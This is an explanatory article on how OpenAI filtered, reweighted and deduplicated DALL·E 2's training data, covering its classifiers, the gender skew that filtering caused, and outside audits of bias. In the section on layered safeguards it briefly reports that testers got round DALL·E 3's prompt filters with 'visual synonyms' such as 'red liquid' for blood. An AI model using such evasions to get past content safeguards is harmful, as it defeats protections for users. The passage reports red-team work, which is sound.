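# How OpenAI filtered, reweighted and deduplicated the training data of DALL·E 2

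## The model, its training data and what OpenAI disclosed

DALL·E 2 was an image generator that OpenAI introduced in 2022. It made pictures from descriptions in ordinary language, such as a photorealistic image of an astronaut riding a horse. OpenAI reported on its product page, *DALL·E 2*, that evaluators preferred the system to the first DALL·E, from January 2021, for realism 88.8% of the time and for matching the caption 71.7% of the time.

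OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on "hundreds of millions" of captioned images from the internet. Such a collection includes violent and sexual images, as well as many near-duplicates. OpenAI described how it changed the collection in a post of 28 June 2022, *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (below, "the write-up"). A pre-training mitigation is a safety measure that changes the training data before the model learns from it.

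OpenAI changed DALL·E 2's training data in three steps. It first used automatic classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It then gave some of the remaining images more weight in training, because the removal had worsened a gender skew. Finally, it kept only one image from each group of near-identical ones it found, so that the model would not reproduce pictures from its training data.

The write-up appeared between the model's preview and its wider release. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022, in a tweet quoted by MobileSyrup, and gave a limited number of trusted users access. On 18 May, OpenAI reported in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that these users had made more than 3 million images and that it would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. The Decoder, a technology news site, described preparing the model for general use as a central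 goal of this phase. The beta opened on 20 July, about three weeks after the write-up. OpenAI no longer offers DALL·E 2. It removed the model from its API, the interface developers' software uses to access its models, on 12 May 2026, according to its list of retired models, *Deprecations*.

### How a diffusion model learns from captioned images

DALL·E 2 belongs to the family of diffusion models. These are image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step, here with a caption as the guide. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, explains the idea with a sugar cube in a cup of tea. The sugar spreads through the tea by a random process, and a diffusion model learns to run a process of that kind backwards. Training repeats a short loop:

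1. Take an image and its caption from the dataset.
2. Choose a noise level at random and mix that much random noise into the image.
3. Give the network the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and let it predict the noise.
4. Compare the prediction with the noise that went in, and adjust the network slightly to shrink the error.

If ε is the true noise and ε̂ is the predicted noise, the error for one image is ‖ε − ε̂‖², the squared difference summed over all pixels. This error is the training loss, and training adjusts the network to make its average over the dataset as small as possible. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes some of that noise and repeats.

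The loss also explains why such a model tends to match the make-up of its data. Early in generation the picture is almost all noise, and a caption such as "a photo of a doctor" fits thousands of training images. The noise hides which of them is correct, so the network's squared error is smallest when it predicts the average of all the candidates, each counted as often as it occurs in the data. Suppose that 80 of every 100 doctors in the dataset are men. The early predictions then resemble men more than women, the random starting noise determines which each picture ends up showing, and over many pictures about 80% show men. OpenAI wrote that generative models "attempt to match the distribution of their training data", including its biases.

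All three of OpenAI's steps depend on this mechanism. A model that has seen almost no pictures of some kind is bad at making them. If the proportions in the data shift, the proportions in the output shift too. An image that occurs hundreds of times under similar captions can dominate the average for those captions, which makes the model more likely to copy it outright.

The match is only approximate, partly because of a technique called guidance. In the common version, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the caption and once without, and the program then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. If w is the strength of the guidance, the program uses (1 + w) times the prediction with the caption minus w times the prediction without it. This makes pictures sharper and more typical of the caption, but less varied. A skew in the dataset may therefore be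 larger in the pictures.

### CLIP, embeddings and GLIDE

DALL·E 2 relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Similar images have embeddings that are close together, and a caption's embedding is close to those of the images it fits. A computer can therefore measure how similar two images are, or how well a caption fits an image, by the distance between their embeddings.

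*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on DALL·E 2, describes two main networks. The prior takes the caption and produces a CLIP image embedding, a set of numbers representing what the picture should contain. The decoder, a diffusion model, turns this embedding into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models enlarge the image to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side. In the paper's notation, P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) · P(z|y), where y is the caption, z the image embedding and x the picture. This means that the probability of a picture given a caption is the probability of its embedding given the caption, times the probability of the picture given both the embedding and the caption.

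The decoder has 3.5 billion parameters and the same architecture as GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image diffusion model from December 2021. GLIDE generates images directly from the caption, without first producing a CLIP image embedding. OpenAI had already filtered GLIDE's training data, and it reused GLIDE to test the filters for DALL·E 2.

For the experiments in their paper, Ramesh and colleagues trained CLIP on about 650 million images and the generating networks on about 250 million. They trained the production version, which the public used, separately and for longer, on a larger dataset that they had filtered "for aesthetic quality and safety", with changes to prevent unwanted memorization. They did not state the size of this dataset, and OpenAI gives only "hundreds of millions" in its write-up. OpenAI also does not discuss there which images CLIP was trained on, although CLIP is part of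 the finished system.

### Classifiers, thresholds and the case for acting early

OpenAI used classifiers to filter the training data because staff could not review hundreds of millions of images. A classifier is a model that gives each image a score, such as how likely it is to show graphic violence. The filter then removes images that score above a chosen threshold. A filter is judged by its recall, the share of bad images it removes, and its precision, the share of removed images that are actually bad.

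In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 images are violent. With a low threshold, the filter might remove 500 images, 98 of them violent. Recall is then 98%, but precision is only about 20%, because the filter also removed 402 harmless images (false positives). With a high threshold, it might remove 80 images, 72 of them violent. Precision rises to 90%, but recall falls to 72%, because 28 violent images (false negatives) stay in the training data. Moving the threshold of a given classifier mostly trades precision for recall or the reverse, while a better classifier improves both.

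OpenAI set its thresholds to favour recall. It reasoned that developers can teach a finished model more by fine-tuning it (training it further on extra images), but that it is "much harder to make the model forget something that it has already learned." This is also OpenAI's main argument for working on the training data at all. If this is right, wrongly removing a harmless picture is a less serious mistake than keeping a violent one, because developers can add the harmless picture back later but can't easily undo what the model learned from the violent one.

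This argument is about the effect of losing individual pictures, so it holds best when the harmless pictures the filter removes are a random sample of the data. If the filter removes a larger share of the harmless pictures of one kind of subject, it also changes the proportions of subjects in the training data.

### Data changes among the other safeguards

The write-up covers only part of what OpenAI did to keep DALL·E 2 within its content policy. OpenAI says it also filtered text prompts and uploaded images, refused requests that the filters flagged, and monitored use with both automated tools and people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for the next model, lists prompt classifiers, blocklists of words and an output check, in which a classifier inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's image system of April 2026, still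 combined checks on prompts, uploads and outputs.

These checks act on one request at a time and don't change what the model can do. For some problems, it is better to start with the training data, which does affect what the model can do. OpenAI warned in the write-up that a model trained on unfiltered data might return explicit images even for innocuous prompts. A prompt filter can't prevent this, because the prompt contains nothing to flag. It also can't prevent a model from answering an ordinary caption with a copy of a training image.

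Prompt filters also miss deliberate evasion. People testing early versions of DALL·E 3 for weaknesses got round the filters with what OpenAI called visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. Removing violent images from the training data only partly prevents this. A model can learn to draw red liquid from pictures of wine and paint, and a person lying on the ground from pictures of a picnic, and a user can then ask for both at once. The example supports OpenAI's conclusion that it needed several layers of safeguards.

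### How far the write-up can serve as evidence

The write-up is OpenAI's account of its own product, published in the weeks before DALL·E 2 opened to a wider public. The DALL·E 3 system card credits it to Alex Nichol, an OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote the papers on GLIDE and DALL·E 2. OpenAI did not release the dataset, the classifiers or the code with it. The post gives percentages for some results but only a direction for others, in words like "generally" and "slightly". It does not give the recall and precision of the finished filters, the size of the models used in the tests or the number of images that people labelled.

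Some of the tests were nonetheless well designed. To judge the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on all the data (the unfiltered model) and one on the data left after filtering (the filtered model). Because the models differed only in their data, any consistent difference in their pictures very probably came from the data. Outside researchers can seldom make this comparison, because it requires training a large model twice. OpenAI also reported that its own safety filter had made the gender skew worse, an unflattering result that suggests the account is candid.

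OpenAI ran these tests on models related to DALL·E 2. The filter comparison used GLIDE, and the models that copied training images were what OpenAI called "internal predecessors" of DALL·E 2. In its write-up, OpenAI does not compare the released system with a version trained on unchanged data.

The findings on GLIDE probably hold in kind for DALL·E 2, whose decoder has GLIDE's architecture and learns in much the same way, but the effects may differ in size. When Ramesh and colleagues showed people grids of images from both designs for the same caption, people judged DALL·E 2's design more diverse in 70.5% of comparisons (±2.8 points). Stronger guidance made GLIDE's pictures for a caption converge on one composition, but had much less of this effect on DALL·E 2's design. A test of gender balance measures variety among pictures for a single prompt, so a skew found in GLIDE could be milder in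 DALL·E 2, or at least different. Ramesh and colleagues called for more research on how the new architecture affects the way a model learns biases from its data.

Outsiders have never been able to check the percentages that OpenAI reported for its own data. While DALL·E 2 was available, they could use it only through OpenAI's service, which filtered prompts and monitored use. A tester who failed to get a violent picture could not easily tell whether the model was unable to draw it or a filter had blocked it. That access ended in May 2026. Researchers can still try the same methods on other datasets and models. Such trials can show whether filtering, reweighting and deduplication work in general and what side effects they have, but they cannot confirm OpenAI's percentages.

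## Removing violent and sexual images

OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data for two kinds of image: graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI trained the classifiers in-house, following a procedure it had first used on data for GLIDE:

1. Write a specification for each category of image to remove.
2. Collect a few hundred positive examples (images that belong in the category) and negative examples (images that do not).
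3. Train a classifier on them and improve it through active learning, which means choosing the images people label next so that each label helps the classifier most.
4. Run the finished classifier over the whole dataset and remove every image that scores above a threshold set to favour recall.

The third step matters because a few hundred examples cannot cover the variety of hundreds of millions of images, and labelling random images wastes effort. If one image in 100 is violent, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten violent images, and most of the others are so plainly harmless that the classifier learns little from them. OpenAI ran two labelling loops, one to reduce false positives and one to reduce false negatives.

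### The two labelling loops

The first loop reduced false positives. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low, for nearly 100% recall, so most of the images it flagged were harmless. People then labelled the flagged images, and each harmless label corrected a mistake. If the classifier had mistaken ketchup stains for blood, for example, its next round of training would include ketchup stains labelled as harmless. The low threshold also meant that labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures.

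This loop cannot find the violent images that the classifier misses, because people see only the images it flags. The near-perfect recall does not rule out such misses, since OpenAI could measure recall only on images that already had labels. For example, if nearly all the violent examples in the labelled set are photographs, the classifier may give drawings of violence very low scores. Its measured recall would stay close to 100%, but labellers would never see the drawings, and labelling another 10,000 flagged images would do little to help.

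OpenAI used a second loop to find these false negatives, starting from violent and sexual images that people had already labelled. It used cross-validation, which means training a classifier on part of the labelled images, testing it on the rest, and repeating with different splits. Testing on held-out images matters because a classifier usually gets its own training examples right, even when it would miss similar new ones. OpenAI trained hundreds of classifiers this way and picked out the positive images that they tended to score as negative. It then searched the unlabelled data for the images most similar to these, and people labelled the results. In the example above, the classifiers would often miss the few labelled drawings of violence, and the search would find many more drawings like them. OpenAI spread the work over many GPUs, so the active learning step took minutes rather than hours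 or days.

Even the second loop needs at least one labelled example of each kind of image. If the labelled set contains no drawings of violence, no version of the classifier can misclassify a labelled one, so the search has no starting point. The filter's real recall therefore depended partly on the specification and the first few hundred examples, and OpenAI published neither.

### The earlier filters for GLIDE

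*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier filters in more technical detail. OpenAI used them to prepare the data for GLIDE (filtered), a small 300-million-parameter version that it released to the public. This is a different model from the filtered one in OpenAI's later comparison. The filters removed pictures of people, violent objects and hate symbols. The paper describes no separate filter for sexual images, but the people filter would have caught most of them.

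To build the people filter, they labelled several thousand random images by whether a person appeared in them. They took three crops of each image and averaged the crops' CLIP embeddings. On these averages they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points. If x is the averaged embedding of a new image and xᵢ is that of the i-th labelled image, the new image's score is

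Σ aᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The weights aᵢ make labelled images with people raise the score and those without lower it. The constant γ sets how quickly a labelled image's influence fades with distance. An image close to many labelled pictures of people therefore gets a high score, and the filter removes any image that scores above zero. Raising b makes the filter stricter, and Nichol and colleagues adjusted b until the filter missed fewer than 1% of the images with people.

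To build the filter for violent objects, Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to search the dataset for words such as "weapon" and "violence", which gave them a few hundred examples. They trained a similar classifier on these, labelled more images near its boundary, where it was least certain, and repeated this several times. They tested both filters on separate batches of 1,024 images and found no false negatives.

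That result is stronger evidence for the people filter than for the violent-object filter. If 1% of images show violent objects, a random batch of 1,024 contains only about ten of them. A filter that misses a quarter of such images would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, so the test can't establish a miss rate below 1%. People appear in far more pictures, so a poor people filter is much less likely to pass the same test by luck.

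A CLIP search for hate symbols found very few images, perhaps because the data's sources had already removed them. Nichol and colleagues instead used a search engine to collect pictures of the swastika and the Confederate flag. They expected the resulting filter to have a strong American and Western bias and to leave other hate symbols in the data.

### How much the filter removed

The filters removed about 5% of DALL·E 2's dataset of hundreds of millions of images, or at least 10 million images. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy.

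Such a high share of false positives is hard to avoid when bad images are rare. A filter's precision follows from three numbers:

precision = recall × share of images that are bad ÷ share of images removed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of images are violent or sexual, and that the filter catches 99% of those and removes 5% of all images. Its precision is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or about 0.20, so only about one in five removed images is violent or sexual. The violent or sexual images it misses make up 0.01% of the data, or 30,000 images in a dataset of 300 million.

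OpenAI did not publish the true share of violent and sexual images, but 1% is a realistic guess. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues ran four safety classifiers on about 1.5 million images from the web. Three of them flagged between 0.94% and 1.18% of the images, and the fourth flagged 3.38%. These classifiers make mistakes too, and they also flag content other than sex and violence.

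### What OpenAI measured

To check the filters, OpenAI prompted two GLIDE models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, for explicit and graphic images. The model trained on filtered data "generally produced less" of this content. OpenAI did not report a rate for either model, how many prompts it tried, or who judged the images.

In May 2022, OpenAI reported a rate for the system as a whole. Fewer than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or publicly shared were flagged as possible policy violations, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of these, or fewer than 15 images in 100,000. But OpenAI had selected users it trusted, and text filters screened their prompts. The rate also excludes images that users neither downloaded nor shared. A model trained on unfiltered data might have had an equally low rate under these conditions.

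OpenAI's recent figures have the same limitation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI still uses safety classifiers on its training data. When OpenAI tested one of the release's two models with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, its safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts. Another 10.4% led to a safe picture, and 0.52% led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. Because the safeguards blocked most of the prompts, we can't tell from these results how much the training filter contributed.

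### Whether filtering removes an ability

Outside researchers could test the effect of filtering on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer, Stability AI, lets anyone download. Stability AI trained version 1.5 on unfiltered data and filtered out sexual images for version 2. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave versions 1.5 and 2.1 the same 1,334 prompts, chosen because they were likely to produce unsafe images, and made ten pictures for each prompt. An automatic checker judged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5 unsafe and 14.4% of those from version 2.1. The newer version made fewer sexual images when prompts explicitly asked for them, but it still drew nude figures for some prompts about art. Results for other kinds of unsafe image, such as violent or hateful ones, were about as bad as before, as expected from a filter aimed at sexual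 content.

The improvement was smaller in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which used other prompts to compare versions 1.4 and 2.0. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 35% to 29% for sexual prompts but went from 39% to 40% across all categories. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity. Similarly, OpenAI filtered the most explicit images out of the training data of its next model, DALL·E 3, but an early version "maintained the ability to generate racy content", according to the company.

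These comparisons don't isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI also changed other parts of the model, including the one that reads the prompt. In a controlled experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model several times on roughly 8 million images, varying the share of unsafe ones. They gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to produce unsafe images, and used a safety classifier to check the resulting images.

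| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Prompts meant to produce unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering clearly helped, and the gap between the first two rows remained when Friedrich and colleagues retrained both models with different random starting points. But the model whose training data contained no flagged images still made many unsafe pictures. The labelling classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers rebuilt the dataset from images that all four of their classifiers had passed. The overall rate fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They concluded that the model was probably combining things it had learned from harmless images.

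The results also support OpenAI's preference for recall. Increasing the share of unsafe images from zero to 1.2% raised the rate by 4 points, while increasing it from 5% to 9.6% added only 0.9 points. If a small share of unsafe images raises the rate this much, it is reasonable to discard many harmless images to get that share close to zero.

The evidence is mixed on OpenAI's warning that an unfiltered model might return explicit images for innocuous prompts. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, the rate of explicit images for harmless prompts stayed near 1% whatever the training data contained. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, prompts that combined a nationality or ethnicity with the word "body" gave inappropriate pictures 36% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 12% in version 2.0. The captions may explain the difference. Friedrich and colleagues mostly used AI-generated images, many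 with machine-written captions, whereas Stable Diffusion learned from web captions, which can link ordinary words to explicit pictures. Over 90% of the images that best matched "Japanese body" in its web data were explicit. DALL·E 2 also learned from captioned internet images, so the Stable Diffusion result is probably the better guide to its behavior.

Other parts of a system can also restore an ability that filtering removed. Testers could not get GLIDE (filtered) to draw recognisable people. Nichol and colleagues then paired it with a public CLIP model, trained on unfiltered data, that steered each picture towards the prompt. The pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. Most of this ability seems to have come from CLIP, since the same CLIP model did as well or better with a public image generator trained on ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs.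 Friedrich and colleagues found a related effect when they used CLIP to read the prompts. Their filtered model made unsafe pictures 14.7% of the time with ordinary CLIP, but 9.6% of the time with a version that other researchers had altered to suppress unsafe concepts. DALL·E 2 also depends on CLIP, so filtering the data for its image-generating networks may not have been enough.

Later training can also undo some of what a filter achieves, even when the added images are harmless. OpenAI had argued for strict filters partly because it could teach the model more afterwards by fine-tuning it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which their four classifiers had judged safe. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because the model had become more capable and realistic in general.

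*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines a proposal to prevent a more serious harm by removing pictures of children from training data. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of these pictures. In tests that used a harmless concept as a stand-in, filtered models could still produce what the filter was supposed to prevent. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters give limited protection when a company controls access to the model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, and none when it releases the model for download.

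### The cost to harmless subjects

Filtering can also make a model worse at drawing subjects that nobody meant to remove. GLIDE (filtered) drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on all the data. Nichol and colleagues thought the smaller dataset was the likely cause. In Creţu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with most pictures of children removed were worse at drawing playgrounds.

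Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of image quality from filtering, but their standard filter removed only 1.2% of the images. OpenAI's filtering removed about four times that share. Most of the removed images were harmless, and a disproportionate number showed women.

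## How filtering worsened gender bias, and the reweighting that followed

OpenAI noticed that filtering had made women rarer in generated images when it compared the two GLIDE models it had trained to check its filters, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first model drew more men than women, while the second drew almost only men. Filter-induced bias is this kind of extra skew, which filtering adds to any skew already in the original images.

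OpenAI suggested two causes. Even if the original dataset shows women and men about equally often, it may show women in sexualised contexts more often, so an accurate filter would still remove more images of women. The classifiers may also be biased and remove harmless images of women more readily than similar images of men. OpenAI did not test how much each cause contributed, and it still listed both in the DALL·E 3 system card 15 months later.

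OpenAI's filters used only images, but every image had a caption. To measure the filters' effect on the whole dataset, OpenAI counted a handful of caption words, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5% (0.86 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.915). If the two words were equally common at first, "woman" went from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses.

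### Why the pictures changed more than the captions

A drop of 8.5% is too small to turn "more men than women" into "almost only men". The mismatch is probably partly because the 8.5% is an average over all subjects. The filters may have removed few pictures of women in gardens and many of women in offices, but OpenAI did not report counts for combinations such as "woman" with "ceo".

Guidance, the technique that makes pictures more typical of their caption, can then enlarge the difference. Nichol and colleagues found that guidance amplified the biases of GLIDE (filtered), the small public model. That model produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", even though a filter had removed pictures of people from its training data.

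A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let r be the number of women per man in images that fit the caption, and r₀ the number of women per man in the whole dataset. With guidance of strength w, an idealised model draws

r × (r ÷ r₀)ʷ

women per man. Suppose that r₀ is 1, that w is 2, and that filtering reduces women's share of CEO pictures from 40% to 25%. Then r falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The share of women in the model's output falls from about 23% to about 4%, which is close to the change OpenAI described.

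In this calculation, guidance enlarges only the part of the skew that is specific to a subject. If the filters had removed the same proportion of women from every subject, r and r₀ would have fallen together, and the output ratio would have dropped by only 8.5%. The CEO result therefore suggests that the filters affected some subjects much more than others. OpenAI did not say how many pictures it looked at, so the result could also be partly chance.

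### Similar losses from other filters

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop in images of women relative to images of men, using a filter for quality rather than safety. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption fits its image and keeps the best 30%. The researchers applied it to 12.8 million captioned web images and used Amazon's face-analysis software to label a sample of about 11,000 that showed a single face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so the ratio of women to men fell by about 13%, somewhat more than in OpenAI's caption count.

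The average doesn't show how the filter's effect varied with age. Female faces passed the filter more often than male faces among people the software judged to be under 20, but less often among older people. Counting the word "woman" doesn't show whether the losses fall mainly on older women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven text filters on web pages that mention named people. Five targeted offensive or toxic language, and each of these removed mentions of a group of women at the highest rate. A list of obscene words, for example, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The other two selected for writing quality and removed more mentions of men.

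Stranisci and Hardmeier also looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the harm filters removed. Among Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five for this group in the unfiltered text. This supports OpenAI's first explanation, that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often, but it doesn't rule out biased classifiers.

### How the reweighting works

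OpenAI could not undo the skew by putting the removed images back, since some of them were violent or sexual. Instead it reweighted the images that were left, which means multiplying the training loss of some images so that they count for more in learning. OpenAI illustrated this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, which leaves twice as many cats as dogs. The correct weight for each animal is its share before filtering divided by its share afterwards:

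| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share after weighting | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each dog image counts twice as much as each cat image. OpenAI described this correction more simply, as doubling the loss of every dog image. The two are equivalent because only the ratio between the weights affects the balance.

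In a real dataset nobody has sorted the images into such groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the weights. It drew images equally from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset and trained the classifier to predict which of the two each image came from. Let U(x) be how common images like x are in the unfiltered data, and F(x) how common they are in the filtered data. Because the two sources are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

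P(unfiltered | x) = U(x) ÷ (U(x) + F(x))

P(filtered | x) = F(x) ÷ (U(x) + F(x))

Dividing the first line by the second leaves U(x) ÷ F(x), which is the weight from the table. For a dog, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the weight is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

OpenAI credited a similar method to *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019). It uses a large, skewed dataset and a small reference dataset with the desired balance, neither of which needs labels for gender or other traits. The method trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and uses its probabilities to weight the skewed images. Choi and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Compared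 with simpler methods, it reduced the gap between the generated faces and the reference data by up to 36.6% when the datasets differed in one trait, and by 32.5% on average when they differed in several.

Choi and colleagues designed the method for a reference dataset that was more representative than the main one, but OpenAI used its own unfiltered web data as the reference. The weights therefore moved the model back towards the bias already in the web images, and even a perfect correction would have left a model that drew more men than women for "a ceo". OpenAI said it wanted to stop the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, and it called bias in the original data a separate and difficult problem.

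### Why the classifier had to be weak

A perfect classifier would have been useless for reweighting, because it would have given every kept image the same weight and left the bias uncorrected. The filters follow a fixed rule that either keeps an image or removes it. If a dataset has N images and the filters remove 5%, each kept image makes up 1/N of the unfiltered data and 1/(0.95N) of the filtered data. Its exact weight is the first number divided by the second, or 0.95.

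The classifier is useful only if it can't identify exactly which images the filters removed. Suppose the filters removed 5% of all images but half of all beach photographs, and the classifier recognises beaches but not which beach photographs were too explicit. Each remaining beach photograph then gets a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, to make up for the missing ones. Kinds of image the filters never removed get a weight of 0.95.

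OpenAI therefore used a linear probe on a small CLIP model. A linear probe multiplies each number in an image's embedding by a constant and adds up the results. In the usual version, the weight for image x is

exp(v · e(x) + c)

where e(x) is the embedding and v and c are the constants the probe learns. A formula this simple can capture broad categories but not the precise boundary of a filter.

Because the probe is simple, it can miss combinations of features. If one part of the embedding represents women and another represents offices, the probe can raise the weight of images with either, but it can't give extra weight to images that combine them. CLIP's embeddings may represent some such combinations directly. If they don't, the probe would correct the overall number of women better than the gender skew within one subject, and that skew probably caused the CEO problem.

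The method also gives the most weight to kept images that resemble the removed ones. For women, these may include many swimwear or lingerie pictures that barely passed the filter for sexual content. Such pictures could then account for part of the recovery in the number of women, and a word count would not show this.

Reweighting also can't restore a kind of image that the filters removed completely, because no examples remain to weight. Choi and colleagues assumed that every kind of image in the reference data also occurs in the skewed data. OpenAI deliberately broke this assumption for explicit images, and its filters may also have broken it for some harmless ones.

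### What OpenAI measured after reweighting

OpenAI repeated its caption count, this time adding up the weights of the images whose captions contained each word. Compared with the unfiltered data, one of the words "man" and "woman" was now 1% less common and the other 1% more common. It is unclear which was which, because the write-up names "man" first but lists the earlier drops as 14% and 6%, which were the figures for "woman" and "man" respectively. Either way, the ratio between the two words was now within about 2% of its original value, compared with 8.5% before reweighting.

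Counting words in the captions is a fair test in one respect, because the classifier saw only images. But the count measures the training data, not the pictures a model makes. OpenAI also said the weights reduced the change for "most" of the words it checked, but it didn't list the words or the exceptions.

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. On the examples of bias already found, the model's behaviour "much more closely matched the unfiltered model". OpenAI didn't report what share of the people in the images were women for the unfiltered, filtered or reweighted model, so readers can't tell how much of the gap remained. It also reported no test on new prompts, so it's unclear whether the correction worked beyond the known cases.

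### DALL·E 2 in use

The problem was public before OpenAI explained how it corrected it. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), written when about 400 people had access, reported that OpenAI's researchers had found that filtering out sexual content made DALL·E 2 generate fewer women in general. Vox called this "erasure", another kind of harm to women. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's April 2022 risks document also showed mostly men for "builder" and mostly women for "flight attendant".

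On 18 July 2022, 20 days after the write-up, OpenAI added a second correction that did not involve the training data. It applied to prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI did not explain the technique, but many people suspected that OpenAI was adding words to the prompts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, lists an article saying that DALL·E 2 added "black" or "female" to some prompts.

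Outside audits still found more men than women in DALL·E 2's pictures. For *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) made 408 pictures with each of three image generators in October 2022, using prompts such as "portrait of a powerful person", and labelled the pictures themselves. DALL·E 2 tended to produce men, both when the prompt gave no trait and across all three groups of traits they tested. They called the results preliminary because the sample was small.

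Three larger audits give percentages. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) had people label 50 pictures for each prompt. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated pictures for 146 professions and counted words such as "man" and "woman" in machine-written captions. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) used face-analysis software on portraits for 1,016 occupations, with two per occupation from DALL·E 2.

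| Audit | Prompts | Women, DALL·E 2 | Women, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and Nushi | "person" | 30% | 66% |
| Luccioni and colleagues | 146 professions | 20% | 38% (version 1.4) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,016 occupations | 42% | 35% |

The gap between 20% and 42% is large, and the audits used different lists of jobs, prompts and ways of identifying women. Still, all the DALL·E 2 figures are below 47%, roughly women's share of American workers. In Luccioni and colleagues' audit, the shortfall was greatest in mixed professions, where women hold about 47% of the jobs. Only 6% of DALL·E 2's pictures of these professions fell into the groups that looked most like pictures of women, compared with 32% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

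Naik and Nushi found that DALL·E 2 exaggerated gender imbalances in both directions. It drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, but too many as primary school teachers and telemarketers. A filter that removes women would lower their share in every occupation, so filtering alone can't explain this pattern. Guidance might, because it pushes each image towards the most typical picture for its caption.

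These audits can't show whether the reweighting worked. Testing that would require comparing three versions of DALL·E 2: one trained on unfiltered data, one on filtered data without weights, and one on filtered data with weights. Outsiders had only the finished product, which also carried the bias of the original web data. Fraser and colleagues made their pictures after the July change, which may have altered their prompts. Luccioni and colleagues, who began in early 2023, said they could not control for changes to prompts or even be sure they were testing the same model from one day to the next. If the July change raised the share of women in these audits, the model would have produced even fewer women without it.

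Luccioni and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion may be more informative about filtering. Women's share fell from 38% in version 1.4 to 33% in version 2, the one trained on filtered data. In the mixed professions, the share of pictures that looked most like pictures of women fell from 32% to 23%. Both changes are in the direction expected from OpenAI's finding, although the filter was not the only difference between the versions.

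### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for especially serious categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI said this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The system card does not mention reweighting. Removing fewer harmless pictures of women addresses the bias more directly than reweighting the pictures that remain, and it can also keep kinds of picture that reweighting can't restore.

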